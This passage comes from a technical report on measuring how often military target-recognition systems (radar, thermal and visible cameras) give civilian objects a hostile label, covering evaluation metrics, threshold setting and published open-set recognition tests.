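One type, a truck-mounted drilling rig with its mast up, accounts for 45 of the 60 hostile labels. Three other types get five each, and the remaining 16 get none. The hostile-label rate is therefore 90% for the rig, 10% for each of those three types and zero for the rest. None of the 20 types has a rate equal to the 6% average. Without the rig, the average would be 15 out of 950, or about 1.6%.

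Weighting the types by how often the weapon would meet them can hide the rig's high rate even more. If one machine in 1,000 is a drilling rig and the other types are equally common, the weighted rate is about 1.7%. This is a fair estimate for the whole district, but the rig's crew still face a 90% chance that their rig will get a hostile label.

Evaluators who count types instead of images need a rule for when the system has failed on a type. Four of the 20 types (20%) get a hostile label at least once, but only one (5%) gets it in more than half of its images.

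### What the usual measures leave out

Most measures depend on the threshold, so it helps to see the same test at several settings.

| Lowest score accepted | Targets with a known label | Targets named correctly | Civilian images with a known label | Civilian images with a hostile label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 1,000 | 920 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 5 | 950 | 890 | 300 | 100 |
| 6 | 900 | 850 | 160 | 60 |
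| 7 | 780 | 750 | 50 | 42 |
| 8 | 500 | 490 | 10 | 10 |

Raising the threshold from 6 to 7 cuts the acceptance rate from 16% to 5%, but the hostile-label rate falls only from 6% to 4.2%, because images of the drilling rig have high scores. Of the 50 rig images, 40 still pass at a threshold of 7, and all ten civilian images that pass at 8 show the rig.

The next table applies the usual measures to these counts. Except where it says otherwise, the threshold is 6.

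| Measure | What it is | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classification rate | Share of target images that pass the threshold with the right name | 85% | Everything about the civilian images |
| Acceptance rate | Share of unfamiliar images with any known label | 16% | Whether the label is hostile |
| AUROC | Chance that a random target image scores above a random civilian one | 0.93 | Wrong names for targets, and the error rate at the threshold in use |
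| False positive rate at 95% detection | Acceptance rate when 95% of target images pass | 30% (threshold 5) | Wrong names for targets, and results at stricter thresholds |
| Correct classification at 5% acceptance | Correct classification rate when 5% of unfamiliar images pass | 75% (threshold 7) | How anyone would find that threshold in practice |
| Area under the OSCR curve | Correct classification rate averaged over all acceptance rates | 0.87 | Which thresholds work well |
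| OpenAUC | Chance that a random target image has the right name and also scores above a random civilian one | 0.87 | Which thresholds work well |
| Operational open-set accuracy | Share of all test images handled correctly at a threshold fixed on other data | 84.5% | The balance between missed targets and accepted civilian objects |

These results would be the same whether the recogniser labelled all 160 accepted civilian images "missile launcher" or all of them "car", but the hostile-label rate would be 16% in the first case and zero in the second.

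The OSCR (open-set classification rate) curve plots the correct classification rate against the acceptance rate as the threshold changes. AUROC is the area under a similar curve that counts every target image that passes the threshold, even if it gets the wrong label. The two areas above come from joining the points in the threshold table with straight lines. Nearly three quarters of each area comes from acceptance rates above 30%, where no sensible user would run the recogniser.

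Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *OpenAUC*, wanted a single number for comparing and training recognisers. They showed that the area under this kind of curve equals the chance described in the table, which is easier to work with than the curve. They also explained why developers should not simply multiply accuracy by AUROC. Suppose nine of ten target images have the right name, and nine score above every civilian image while the tenth scores below them all. Accuracy and AUROC are both 0.9, and their product is 0.81 whether or not the misnamed image is also the low-scoring one. If it is, OpenAUC is 0.9, because a threshold can remove that image and leave nine correctly named ones. If they are different images, OpenAUC is 0.8.

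Operational open-set accuracy is closer to how people would use a recogniser, because it applies one threshold, chosen beforehand to maximise accuracy on separate validation images. (The worked test simply uses 6.) Van den Bergh and colleagues' version counts every test image equally, so the recogniser here scores 84.5% for handling 850 targets and 840 civilian images correctly out of 2,000. A recogniser that named 950 targets correctly but accepted 260 civilian images would have the same accuracy, so a buyer couldn't tell the two apart from that figure alone.

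Measuring correct classification at a fixed acceptance rate avoids averaging over useless thresholds, but someone has to choose the rate. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses 5%, while *LORD* (Koch, Riess and Köhler, 2023) reports the range from zero to 10%. Van den Bergh and colleagues go as low as 0.01%, which would be a tenth of an image in the worked test.

Some recognisers can't reach a low acceptance rate. Bisgin and colleagues found that networks often give many images a probability of 1 to any reasonable precision, so no threshold can separate them. If 30 of the drilling rig's images had a probability of exactly 1, any threshold that accepted a target would also accept those 30, making an acceptance rate below 3% impossible. A results table may therefore have a blank because the recogniser can't reach that rate, not because the measurement is missing.

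For civilian objects, the simplest improvement is to draw the curve with the hostile-label rate on the horizontal axis. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999) uses nearly the same curve for aircraft, plotting the share of hostile aircraft declared hostile against the share of friendly aircraft declared hostile. In the worked test, the curve would pass through 90% of targets at a hostile-label rate of 6%, and 78% at 4.2%. It would show that a stricter threshold helps civilians much less than one would expect from the acceptance rate.

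### What counts as a false positive

Papers use "false positive" for several different errors. The worked test contains at least four candidates:

| Meaning of "false positive" | Number in the worked test |
|---|---|
| An unfamiliar image with any known label | 160 |
| Any image with the wrong known label, including misnamed targets | 210 |
| A civilian image with a hostile label | 60 |
| A target image that the recogniser rejects | 100 |

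Bisgin and colleagues use the first meaning, so their false positive rate is what this report calls the acceptance rate. The second meaning comes from ordinary classification, where a tank labelled "armoured carrier" is a false positive for the carrier class. A military reader would probably expect the third. The last can appear in papers on out-of-distribution detection, some of which treat the unfamiliar images as the positives that the system should find. One paper's "false positive rate" may therefore count civilian objects given a hostile label, while another's counts missed tanks.

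Counting misnamed targets and accepted civilian images together can also make a recogniser look safer than it is. The open-set F-score combines precision (the share of known labels that are correct) with recall (the share of targets named correctly). In the worked test, precision is 850 out of 1,060, recall is 850 out of 1,000, and the F-score is 0.83. A second recogniser that rejects the 50 misnamed targets but accepts 50 more civilian images would still have 850 correct labels and 210 wrong ones. Its F-score would be the same, although its acceptance rate would be 21% instead of 16%. Wang and colleagues prove that if a recogniser gives enough wrong labels, another can match its F-score without rejecting any unfamiliar images.

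### The dispute over AUROC

Bisgin and colleagues "vigorously discourage" the use of AUROC for open-set recognition because it measures only whether known images score above unfamiliar ones, not whether the known images get the right names. They also think it leads to wrong conclusions about which method is best. In one of their tests, the method with the highest AUROC (0.98) named 21% of known images correctly when 0.1% of unfamiliar images were accepted as known, while a method with an AUROC of 0.95 named 36% correctly.

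Other researchers accept the first objection but still use the measure. Koch and colleagues report AUROC because it doesn't depend on a threshold, and they also report correct classification at low acceptance rates. Bahavan and colleagues call AUROC "flawed" for ignoring accuracy, but report it too. Wang and colleagues give the best argument for measures that don't need a threshold. The right threshold depends on how many unfamiliar objects the recogniser will encounter, which developers don't know during training. If they compare methods at one arbitrary threshold, they might discard a method that works better at the threshold the user eventually chooses.

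Bisgin and colleagues have softened their position in practice. All four also co-wrote the 2026 paper by van den Bergh and colleagues, which reports AUROC as a measure of rejection alone. That paper relies mainly on the area under the OSCR curve and on operational open-set accuracy, but says that both are harder to interpret than AUROC and ordinary accuracy. Using this area is also a change, since Bisgin and colleagues had argued that researchers can't properly compute it when the curves of different methods stop at different acceptance rates.

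For civilian objects, the complaint about names is not the most serious one. It makes little difference to a harvester's driver whether the recogniser confuses tanks with armoured carriers. The averaging over thresholds matters much more, as a comparison of two extreme recognisers shows:

- With the first, a tenth of the civilian images score above every target, and the rest score below every target.
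- With the second, a tenth of the targets score below every civilian image, and the rest score above every civilian image.

Two systems can have the same AUROC of 0.9 even though a buyer who cared about civilians would clearly prefer one of them. That system can accept 90% of the targets without accepting any civilian images. The other can't accept any targets without also accepting a tenth of the civilian images.

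AUROC also averages over object types. In the worked test, it is 0.93 overall but only about 0.6 for targets against the drilling rig. Developers can reasonably use AUROC to shortlist methods, especially if they calculate it separately for each type. A buyer can't use it to work out how often a finished recogniser will label civilian objects as hostile, because that rate depends on a threshold and on the labels.

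### Counting errors in whole scenes

The measures so far are meant for a recogniser that receives one cropped image per object. A detector that searches a whole scene may draw a box anywhere, draw several boxes around one object, or miss the object. There is no natural total of boxes it could have drawn, so object detection researchers often use two other measures.

Absolute open-set error is the number of unfamiliar objects that get a known label. Wilderness impact compares the detector's precision with and without unfamiliar objects in the scenes:

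wilderness impact = (precision without unfamiliar objects ÷ precision with them) − 1

If a detector gave the objects in the worked test the same labels as before, its absolute open-set error would be 160. In scenes that contained only the targets, 850 of its 900 labels would be correct, a precision of 94.4%. Adding the civilian objects would bring the total to 1,060 labels and lower precision to 80.2%, so wilderness impact would be 0.18. Researchers often calculate wilderness impact at the threshold where the detector finds a fixed share of the known objects, such as 80%, so that a detector can't get a better result merely by finding fewer of them.

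Both measures depend on how crowded the scenes are. With ten times as many civilian objects and the same acceptance rate, the absolute open-set error would be 1,600 and wilderness impact would be 1.8. This is useful for estimating how many wrong labels to expect in a particular town, but it means results from a town and a desert aren't comparable. Both measures also penalize labeling a drilling rig "car" as much as labeling it "missile launcher".

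An evaluator can still calculate a hostile-label rate for whole scenes by dividing the number of unfamiliar civilian objects labelled hostile by the total number of such objects in the ground truth. This requires counting rules, preferably written before the test, including how much a box must overlap an object to count as its label. If a rig gets one box marked "bus" and another marked "missile launcher", the safer rule is to count the rig as hostile. Objects that the detector misses stay in the total, but the report should include their number, because the detector might find and mislabel them from closer up. Hostile boxes on empty ground need a separate count, for example per square kilometre.

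In video, a detector has a new chance to mislabel an object in every frame. If an object has a 1.6% chance of a hostile label in each frame and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one hostile label in 50 frames is 55%. Real frames are far from independent because successive views look alike, so the true figure could lie anywhere between 1.6% and 55%. If the weapon acts on a single hostile label, the evaluator should count encounters in which any frame gets one. If the weapon acts only after ten successive frames get the same hostile label, the evaluator should count only encounters in which that happens.

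### Setting the threshold

A threshold chosen to accept 95% of known images doesn't limit errors on unfamiliar ones. In the worked test, that threshold would be 5, which gives a hostile-label rate of 10%.

The developer needs examples of unfamiliar objects to control errors on them, but using the test objects for this makes the result meaningless. If the evaluator raises the threshold until 50 of the 1,000 civilian images pass, the acceptance rate is 5% because the evaluator chose it, and the true rate on new objects could be much higher. At that threshold, 40 of the 50 accepted images show the drilling rig, so a new set of 20 types with three such machines in it would have an acceptance rate of at least 12%.

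Correct classification at a fixed acceptance rate always has this problem, because it uses the test's own unfamiliar images to set the threshold. That is acceptable for comparing two methods on the same images, since both thresholds are set the same way. But it doesn't show that a user could find a threshold that accepts 5% of unfamiliar objects in the field.

The developer therefore needs stand-ins, which are civilian objects that appear in neither the training set nor the test. Suppose the developer in the worked test had images of ten other civilian types and chose the threshold of 6 because 5% of those images passed. On the 20 test types, 16% passed. The 5% rate didn't hold for new objects, and the developer could discover this only because the two groups had no types in common.

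Negative classes are a poor substitute for objects the recogniser was not trained on, because it has already learned to reject them. Koch and colleagues call an evaluation "biased" if it includes new images of such classes. These classes are also a poor basis for choosing a threshold, because even a lenient threshold rejects nearly all of them and so may accept many objects the recogniser was not trained on.

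This may explain an odd result from van den Bergh and colleagues. They compared a network that had a garbage class with one trained on known classes only, using the maximum softmax rule for both. The known classes were types of dog, and the unfamiliar ones were other four-legged animals.

| Measure | Known classes only | With a garbage class |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.801 | 0.845 |
| Correct classification at 1% acceptance | 21.8% | 25.8% |
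| Correct classification at 10% acceptance | 50.5% | 55.8% |
| Operational open-set accuracy | 76.4% | 65.2% |

The garbage class improved every measure except the one with a threshold fixed in advance. Since the network did better at the same acceptance rates, its worse result on that measure probably came from the threshold, which was set on validation images that included the negative classes but not the unfamiliar ones. The same pattern appeared in the two other large tests, although the gain in AUROC was tiny in one of them. A developer who looked only at AUROC would have chosen the network that did worse at the fixed threshold.

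Bahavan and colleagues reject operational open-set accuracy because it needs a stand-in set. They argue that such sets often come from a different dataset, so the threshold may have little to do with the real boundary between known and unfamiliar classes. This is a real risk, but anyone who uses a reject rule has to set a threshold somehow, so leaving out the measure doesn't remove the risk. Bahavan and colleagues also used images from other datasets as stand-ins, to tune a different setting in their own method.

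It is better to choose stand-ins that are about as hard to reject as the test objects and were recorded with the same sensor. A threshold chosen on garden sheds, for example, would probably be too low for cranes.

### Limits instead of prices

Choosing a threshold also means judging how many missed targets to accept in exchange for one fewer civilian object labelled hostile. One approach is to assign a weight to each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest expected loss. Ralston worked this out for air defence, where a system combines several sensors to decide whether an aircraft is hostile.

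In one of Ralston's invented examples, a sensor reports "hostile" for 30% of hostile aircraft and 5% of friendly ones. If 900 of 1,000 aircraft are friendly, the sensor will report 45 friendly and 30 hostile aircraft as hostile. If the only choice is to declare all 75 hostile or all 75 friendly, declaring them hostile is better only if missing a hostile aircraft is more than 1.5 times as bad as declaring a friendly one hostile.

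So the result can depend on small differences in penalties that nobody can measure. Ralston describes the penalties as "subjective judgments" by commanders. *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008) likewise calls the penalties for wrong labels "difficult to quantify". Ralston's calculation counts neutral aircraft as friendly, so mislabeling a civilian airliner carries the same penalty as mislabeling an allied fighter. It also needs the probability of each sensor report for each type of aircraft, and nobody has measured those probabilities for unfamiliar types.

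*Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets* (Albrecht, 2005), a dissertation from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, extended a framework that chooses sensors, a method for combining them and several decision thresholds. Military users set limits that the system has to meet, and don't have to specify how serious each error would be. The framework also covers objects from classes that the classifiers were not trained on.

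In the worked test, a user might require a hostile-label rate of at most 5% and a correct classification rate of at least 75%. Of the five settings in the threshold table, only the threshold of 7 meets both limits. The user might also require that no civilian type have a hostile-label rate above 25%. At a threshold of 7, the drilling rig's rate is 80%. At 8 it falls to 20%, but the correct classification rate is then only 49%. None of the five settings meets all three limits, so the developer would have to change the recogniser and not just its threshold.

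Albrecht compared systems by the share of possible threshold settings that met the limits. In some cases, 25% of settings met them for a system that modelled a series of observations over time, compared with 1% for one that matched observations to stored templates. A system with a larger share can still meet the limits if somebody sets a threshold slightly wrong or conditions change a little. It doesn't necessarily make fewer errors at the setting in use, and the share depends on the range of settings the analyst considers.

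Setting a limit also involves weighing hostile labels on civilian objects against lost correct identifications. In the worked test, raising the threshold from 6 to 7 prevents 18 hostile labels on civilian images and loses 100 correct identifications, or between five and six for each hostile label prevented. A user who insists on a 5% limit accepts that exchange, perhaps without knowing it. But a commander or a lawyer can discuss "no civilian type above 25%" much more easily than a ratio that weighs one error against the other, and an evaluator can check whether a recogniser meets it.

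### What a test report should contain

A hostile-label rate means little without the detection rate at the same threshold, because a recogniser that rejects every object has a hostile-label rate of zero. The most direct comparison is with the share of targets that get any hostile label, since a tank labelled "armoured carrier" is still labelled hostile. The correct classification rate is also worth reporting, because some users may attack only certain classes.

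The report should also list which hostile class the system assigns to each type of civilian object. If the drilling rig is always labelled "missile launcher", a user could require a human check of every object given that label, or the developer could collect more images of trucks with masts. Neither would know to do this from the total of 60 alone.

Results by type reveal what was in the test, so only the buyer should get them while the objects are still in use.

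The table gives the minimum, filled in for the worked test:

| What to report | Worked test |
|---|---|
| Hostile-label rate by type | Drilling rig 90%, three types 10% each, 16 types 0% (50 images per type) |
| Worst type | Truck-mounted drilling rig with its mast up, 45 of 50 images |
| Hostile class assigned | Drilling rig: "missile launcher" 45 times. Other three types: "tank" 10 times, "armoured carrier" 5 times |
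| Threshold and how it was set | Highest raw score of at least 6, chosen so that 5% of images of ten other civilian types passed |
| Detection rate at that threshold | 900 of 1,000 target images got a hostile label, 850 of them the correct one |

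## What have published tests found?

Several groups have tested whether target recognition systems can reject vehicles and aircraft they were not trained on. In the best recent radar result, a randomly chosen target scored higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar object about 95% of the time, but the system still labelled many unfamiliar objects as targets. None of the tests below reports how often civilian objects were labelled hostile. Most of the unfamiliar objects in these tests are military, and results for the few civilian ones are usually averaged with those for tanks and guns.

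### Radar

Flynn and colleagues, at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, tested whether computing power could make up for a shortage of real radar images. They trained networks mainly on synthetic images, which a program makes by tracing radar pulses as they bounce off a 3D model of a vehicle. They then added as many as 250 real images and tested the networks on the remaining real ones.

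Besides the ten mission targets and three in-library confusers, the test included out-of-library confusers that the networks had not been trained on. Flynn and colleagues don't say which types these were or how many, so a reader can't tell whether any were civilian.

The researchers trained 25 copies of one network, which differed only in their random starting values. They used the objectosphere loss, which should make confusers produce short feature vectors. The system rejected an image if the average length of its feature vectors across the copies fell below a threshold. To choose a label, one version averaged the copies' class scores, and another used a small extra network that learned how to combine them.

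| Measure | Real training images | One model | 25 models, averaged | 25 models, extra network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0 | 0.823 | 0.797 | 0.813 |
| AUROC | 250 | 0.912 | 0.952 | 0.951 |
| Targets named correctly, no rejection | 0 | 43% | 35% | 33% |
| Targets named correctly, no rejection | 250 | 86% | 92% | 92% |
| Overall accuracy, with rejection | 0 | 41% | 32% | 39% |
| Overall accuracy, with rejection | 250 | 71% | 74% | 76% |

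Real images helped far more than extra models. Adding 250 real images raised a single model's overall accuracy from 41% to 71%, and averaging 25 models then raised accuracy only to 74%. Without real images, averaging made the results worse, probably because the models shared the same mistakes.

Overall accuracy counts a confuser as correct only if the system rejects it. With 250 real images and 25 averaged models, overall accuracy was much lower than the 92% for naming targets. Flynn and colleagues attribute the gap largely to confusers that the system labelled as classes 6 and 9. They identify these classes only by number, so the system may have labelled the confusers as tanks, trucks or something else.

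A system with an AUROC of 0.952 can still make many such errors. Even at the best threshold, the share of confusers it accepts and the share of targets it rejects can add up to √(2 × (1 − 0.952)), or 31%. It could therefore accept nearly a third of the confusers at a threshold that rejects no targets.

The overall accuracy may also be too high. Flynn and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the share of confusers rejected minus the share of targets rejected. They mention no separate data for this step, so they apparently used the test images. The published accuracy also combines out-of-library confusers with new images of in-library confusers, which the networks had learned to reject, so accuracy on the out-of-library types alone could be lower.

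The extra network's small gain is also hard to interpret. Flynn and colleagues say it came from rejecting about 10% more of the confusers, but the reject rule they describe depends on the feature vectors of the 25 models, which the extra network doesn't change. A different threshold might explain the gain.

The most recent radar study with many civilian types is Shaya's experiment on missing viewing angles, in which networks mislabeled up to 89.5% of the images of the ten affected types as one of the other 30. This wasn't a full open-set test, because the networks had seen the ten types from other angles and had no reject rule. A user could easily miss the problem, because accuracy on the other 30 types at the test angles was between 69% and 86%. Shaya suggests sending an image to a human analyst when the nearest training angle for any candidate type is too far away. That would help with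 known types seen from new angles, but a harvester that was never in the training set wouldn't be a candidate.

In *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues trained a network on seven of the ten standard MSTAR vehicles, including the D7 bulldozer and the ZIL-131 truck. They held out the BMP-2 and BTR-70 armoured vehicles and the T-72 tank. For each known class, the network learns a "reciprocal point" that represents everything outside the class. Training pushes images of the class away from this point, and the system rejects an image that lies too close to it.

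The paper's method had an accuracy of 89.0%, compared with 86.7% for the maximum logit rule and 73.7% for OpenMax. By the paper's image counts, 1,838 of the 2,425 test images showed known vehicles, so a recogniser that named all of those correctly and never rejected anything would score 75.8%, which is better than OpenMax.

If accuracy means the share of images handled correctly, the best method made about 267 errors. Depending on how many of those errors were on unfamiliar vehicles, it mistook between 0% and 45% of the 587 images of such vehicles for known ones.

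The choice of classes also makes this test a poor guide to the risk for civilians. Labeling the unfamiliar T-72 as a T-62, an older tank in the training set, counts as a failure, although a user looking for tanks might accept that label. The bulldozer was also in the training set, so mistaking it for a T-62 counts as ordinary confusion between known classes, and the published averages don't show how often this happened.

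Researchers have run tests of this kind on MSTAR for over 20 years, and their methods have changed much more than their choice of objects. Ramamoorthy and Casasent (2004), in *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data*, tried to reject two confusers that earlier studies had used and two new ones. They also extended the task to eight target classes and two confusers, which used all ten vehicles. Zelnio and Pavy (2019), in *Open set SAR target classification*, combined a neural network with a separate method for rejecting target types absent from training. Richards's test on the ZSU-23 is part of the same line of work.

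### Thermal and visible cameras

The main recent infrared study is *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, by Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025). They wanted to add a way to reject unfamiliar objects to a finished classifier without changing the classifier. They trained a second network on the same known classes, adjusted its class scores to a common scale, and multiplied each adjusted score by the classifier's probability for that class. If the highest product is below a threshold, the system rejects the image. Neither network needs examples of unfamiliar objects.

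They used the thermal half of the DSIAC database, in which they count 11 classes, two of them civilian. They divided the classes in three ways:

| Known classes | Unfamiliar classes | Known images named correctly | AUROC | AUROC of three older methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven military types | T-72, ZSU-23, pickup, sport utility vehicle | 82.9% | 0.90 | 0.56–0.80 |
| Five tracked military types | Four wheeled military types, pickup, sport utility vehicle | 78.7% | 0.79 | 0.53–0.67 |
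| Four wheeled military types, pickup, sport utility vehicle | Five tracked military types | 69.9% | 0.87 | 0.45–0.80 |

The tests in the first two rows come close to measuring how often a system gives a civilian vehicle a hostile label. All the known classes are military, so whenever the system accepts an image of the pickup as a known class, it gives the pickup a hostile label. Cuellar and colleagues could have calculated the rate by counting the pickup images accepted at a stated threshold, but they report a single AUROC for all the unfamiliar classes together.

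That average could hide good or bad results for the civilian vehicles. If the four unfamiliar classes in the first row had equal numbers of images, the overall AUROC is the mean of the four classes' AUROCs. The average for the two civilian vehicles could then be as low as 0.79, if the system separated both military vehicles perfectly, or as high as 1. In the second row, with six unfamiliar classes, the range is from 0.37 to 1, so the system might have scored pickups higher than the tanks it was trained on.

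In the third row, the pickup and the sport utility vehicle are known classes, and all the unfamiliar objects are military. A high AUROC there shows that the system can tell that a tank is not one of the wheeled vehicles it was trained on. The test doesn't measure how the system handles unfamiliar civilian objects.

The study also shows why evaluators should measure rejection directly. When Cuellar and colleagues replaced their small network with a larger one in the first experiment, accuracy on known classes rose slightly, from 82.9% to 83.8%, but AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.82. By contrast, Xiao and colleagues had found on MSTAR that methods better at naming known vehicles also tended to be better at rejecting unfamiliar ones.

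An older study, *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022), used the same database with both kinds of camera. Its eight classes were six military vehicles, the pickup and the sport utility vehicle. In each of three random draws, five classes were treated as known and the other three as unfamiliar. The method adds a yes-or-no classifier for each known class. The main network picks the most likely class, and the classifier for that class then accepts or rejects the label. The table compares the method's AUROC with that of the maximum softmax rule.

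| Distance | Visible: new method | Visible: softmax | Thermal: new method | Thermal: softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 m | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 3,000 m | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Distance affected the results more than the choice of method did. At 3,000 metres, results varied widely between runs. The new method's standard deviations were 0.07 to 0.09, several times larger than its lead over softmax. Its advantage was clearer in the share of all images handled correctly, which was 86% for thermal images from all three distances, compared with 78% for softmax.

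These results are hard to apply to civilians because Safaei and colleagues drew the held-out classes at random and don't report which ones they drew. Three of the eight classes can be held out in 56 ways. In 20 (36%), all three are military. In 30 (54%), one civilian vehicle is unfamiliar and the other is known, and in only 6 (11%) are both unfamiliar. In the most common case, the system might label an unfamiliar pickup "sport utility vehicle", which is harmless, or "T-72", which could get the driver killed, and AUROC counts both errors the same.

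Results in the two studies also depend heavily on the set-up. On thermal images from DSIAC, the softmax rule had an AUROC of 0.92 in Safaei and colleagues' study, while an improved version of the same rule had only 0.80 in the first experiment by Cuellar and colleagues. The two teams held out different classes, and Cuellar and colleagues shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, compared with 224 by 224 in the earlier study. A buyer therefore can't rank two products by comparing AUROCs from separate papers, even if both papers used the same database.

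Radar researchers had long studied open-set recognition for ATR under the name "confuser rejection" when Safaei and colleagues wrote what they believed was the first work on it. Scherreik and Rigling (2015) had also already tested it on infrared images, in *An evaluation of open set recognition for FLIR images*. They divided vehicles into wheeled vehicles, armoured personnel carriers and tanks, and left one or more of these groups out of training. They compared the 1-vs-set machine, ordinary classifiers, and a method that learns a probability threshold from data. Leaving out all the wheeled vehicles is a harder and more realistic test than leaving out one model of tank, because nothing similar remains in the training data. But many wheeled vehicles are military, so results for that group wouldn't give a rate for civilian vehicles either.

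### Aircraft seen from above

A 2017 test at Sandia National Laboratories probably included many more civilian objects than the vehicle tests, although nobody counted them. For *Open Set Recognition of Aircraft in Aerial Imagery using Synthetic Template Models*, Bapst, Tran and colleagues cut pictures of aircraft out of Google Earth images of airports and military bases. Their main target was the C-130, a military transport with four propellers. They trained a second recogniser for the P-3, a patrol aircraft.

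The test used 221 pictures of the C-130, 166 of the P-3 and 15 of the Il-38, a Russian aircraft that looks much like the P-3. Another 737 pictures showed "other" aircraft of many shapes and sizes, including passenger jets, and ten showed background. The training images were synthetic, made from a single 3D model of each target, because an army may have no photographs of a new enemy aircraft.

The recognisers generally distinguished the targets well from the "other" aircraft, but less well from similar military aircraft. Bapst and colleagues concluded that their best method couldn't tell the P-3 from the Il-38. A second method, trained on synthetic images of the P-3, would have accepted C-130s as often as real P-3s.

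The good results on "other" aircraft need some caution. Bapst and colleagues cropped every picture to a size that suited the C-130, so smaller aircraft left space around the edges and passenger jets didn't fit in the frame. They acknowledge that this favoured the target. A recogniser could reject an airliner partly because its wingtips are missing, which might not happen in a system that sizes each picture to fit the object. Bapst and colleagues also grouped all 737 pictures of other aircraft under one label, so there is no separate result for airliners. Some recognisers were trained with part of this group as negative examples.

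Setting a threshold was also difficult. Real aircraft scored very differently from the synthetic images, so a threshold based on synthetic images alone would have been wrong, and correcting it required some real pictures of the target. A supplier who trains on synthetic images of a rare missile launcher could have the same problem, and a high AUROC wouldn't reveal it.

Finding unfamiliar aircraft in a whole radar scene is harder still. *OSAD* (Xiao, Li and Wang, 2024) describes a detector that finds aircraft and marks unfamiliar types as unknown. It scored 18.4 out of 100 in average precision for unknown aircraft, up from 0 for a detector that couldn't do the task, but most of the problem remains unsolved. The score also doesn't distinguish between overlooking an unfamiliar aircraft and giving it a known label.

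### The missing results for civilian objects

Most of these tests measure whether a system can detect that an object's type was not in its training data. Whether the object is military or civilian does not affect the score. *FSCE* (2026) even lists the D7 bulldozer among MSTAR's "ground military vehicles", following the usual description of the dataset.

One argument for using military vehicles anyway is that an unfamiliar tank looks more like the tanks on the training list than a pickup does, so it should be harder to reject. A recogniser that rejects a T-72 after training on the T-62 might then be expected to reject most civilian vehicles too. The Sandia results fit this argument, since the closest military lookalikes caused the most trouble.

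An object can look very different from a target to the human eye and still share the features that the network uses. In experiments by Li and colleagues, networks were as confident about striped textures as about objects they had been trained on. An excavator with its arm extended may be closer to a tank in those features than another military vehicle, such as a radar truck, is. Success in rejecting military confusers is therefore some evidence that a system will reject pickups, but weak evidence that it will reject machines with tracks, masts or long booms.

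Researchers could fill part of the gap without collecting new images. They could repeat Cuellar and colleagues' first DSIAC experiment, set the threshold on other data, and report separately how many pickup images get a military label. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) already separates its results by class. It removes cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats from training one at a time, and calculates an AUROC for each. All three classes are civilian, so the test can't produce a hostile label, but a similar test with warships among the known classes could.

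### Do the methods work on new kinds of object?

The best evidence on this comes from ordinary photographs. Bisgin and colleagues designed three tests with images from ImageNet.

| Test | Known classes | Negative classes | Unfamiliar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to reject | Dogs | Other four-legged animals | Devices, vehicles, food |
| Intermediate | Some hunting dogs | Other hunting dogs | Other four-legged animals |
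| Hard to reject | Classes from several groups | Other classes from the same groups | Other classes from the same groups |

The researchers trained networks in three ways: on known classes only, with a garbage class, and with the entropic open-set loss. They combined each network with five reject rules, for 15 combinations per test.

The next table shows what the entropic loss added with the maximum softmax rule. Each figure is the share of known images classified correctly at a threshold that accepted 10% of the negative images or 10% of the unfamiliar ones.

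| Test | Against negative classes: known classes only → entropic loss | Against unfamiliar classes: known classes only → entropic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reject | 44% → 68% | 55% → 67% |
| Intermediate | 34% → 61% | 44% → 48% |
| Hard to reject | 43% → 66% | 54% → 57% |

Training with negatives raised the share by 22 to 27 percentage points against new images of the negative classes in every test. The gain against unfamiliar classes was 12 points in the easy test but only 3 or 4 in the others. By analogy, a recogniser trained to reject cranes might become much better at rejecting cranes but only slightly better at rejecting drilling rigs.

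More elaborate reject rules had the same limit. With the network trained with the entropic loss, and 1% of unfamiliar images accepted as known, OpenMax raised the share of known images named correctly from 41% to 59% in the easy test. In the hard test, OpenMax and the simpler rule both named 29% correctly. When only 0.1% of unfamiliar images could be accepted, the best of the 15 combinations named 36% of known images correctly in the easy test, 11% in the intermediate one and 10% in the hard one.

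The three tests used photographs of animals and everyday objects, and all the networks had the same basic design, so the exact figures won't apply to tanks and harvesters. The hard test is probably the best guide to how a system would handle civilian machines that resemble targets.

Later work has changed the ranking of the methods. Bisgin and colleagues found that the garbage class did worse than the entropic loss in nearly every comparison. In the 2026 study by van den Bergh and colleagues, however, the garbage class did best when the negatives resembled known classes.

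Newer reject rules still often accept images from held-out classes in small photograph collections. *TriScore* (2026) compares several rules on four such tests. At 95% detection, its proposed rule had an average false positive rate of 50% and the older nearest-neighbour rule had 49%, so both accepted about half of the unfamiliar images. Rates varied widely between tests. The maximum softmax rule had a rate of 12% on handwritten digits but 65% on small ImageNet photographs. The images and classes differ from those in the tests by Bisgin and colleagues, so this isn't a replication, but it also shows that success on easy unfamiliar classes is weak evidence of success on hard ones.

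The radar experiment by Shaya found a similar problem with vehicles. When ten civilian types lacked training images within 30 degrees of the test angle, accuracy on those ten ranged from 18.5% to 40.5% across 12 runs. Most of the variation came from which ten types lacked those images, and little came from the random starting values. Two evaluators who tested the same recogniser design on different sets of ten types could therefore reach very different conclusions.

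Among the military tests, the one by Flynn and colleagues has the right design for measuring how well rejection carries over to new types of object, because it includes both in-library and out-of-library confusers. Separate acceptance rates for the two groups would show how much the networks' success depended on training on the same types of object.

### What the tests included

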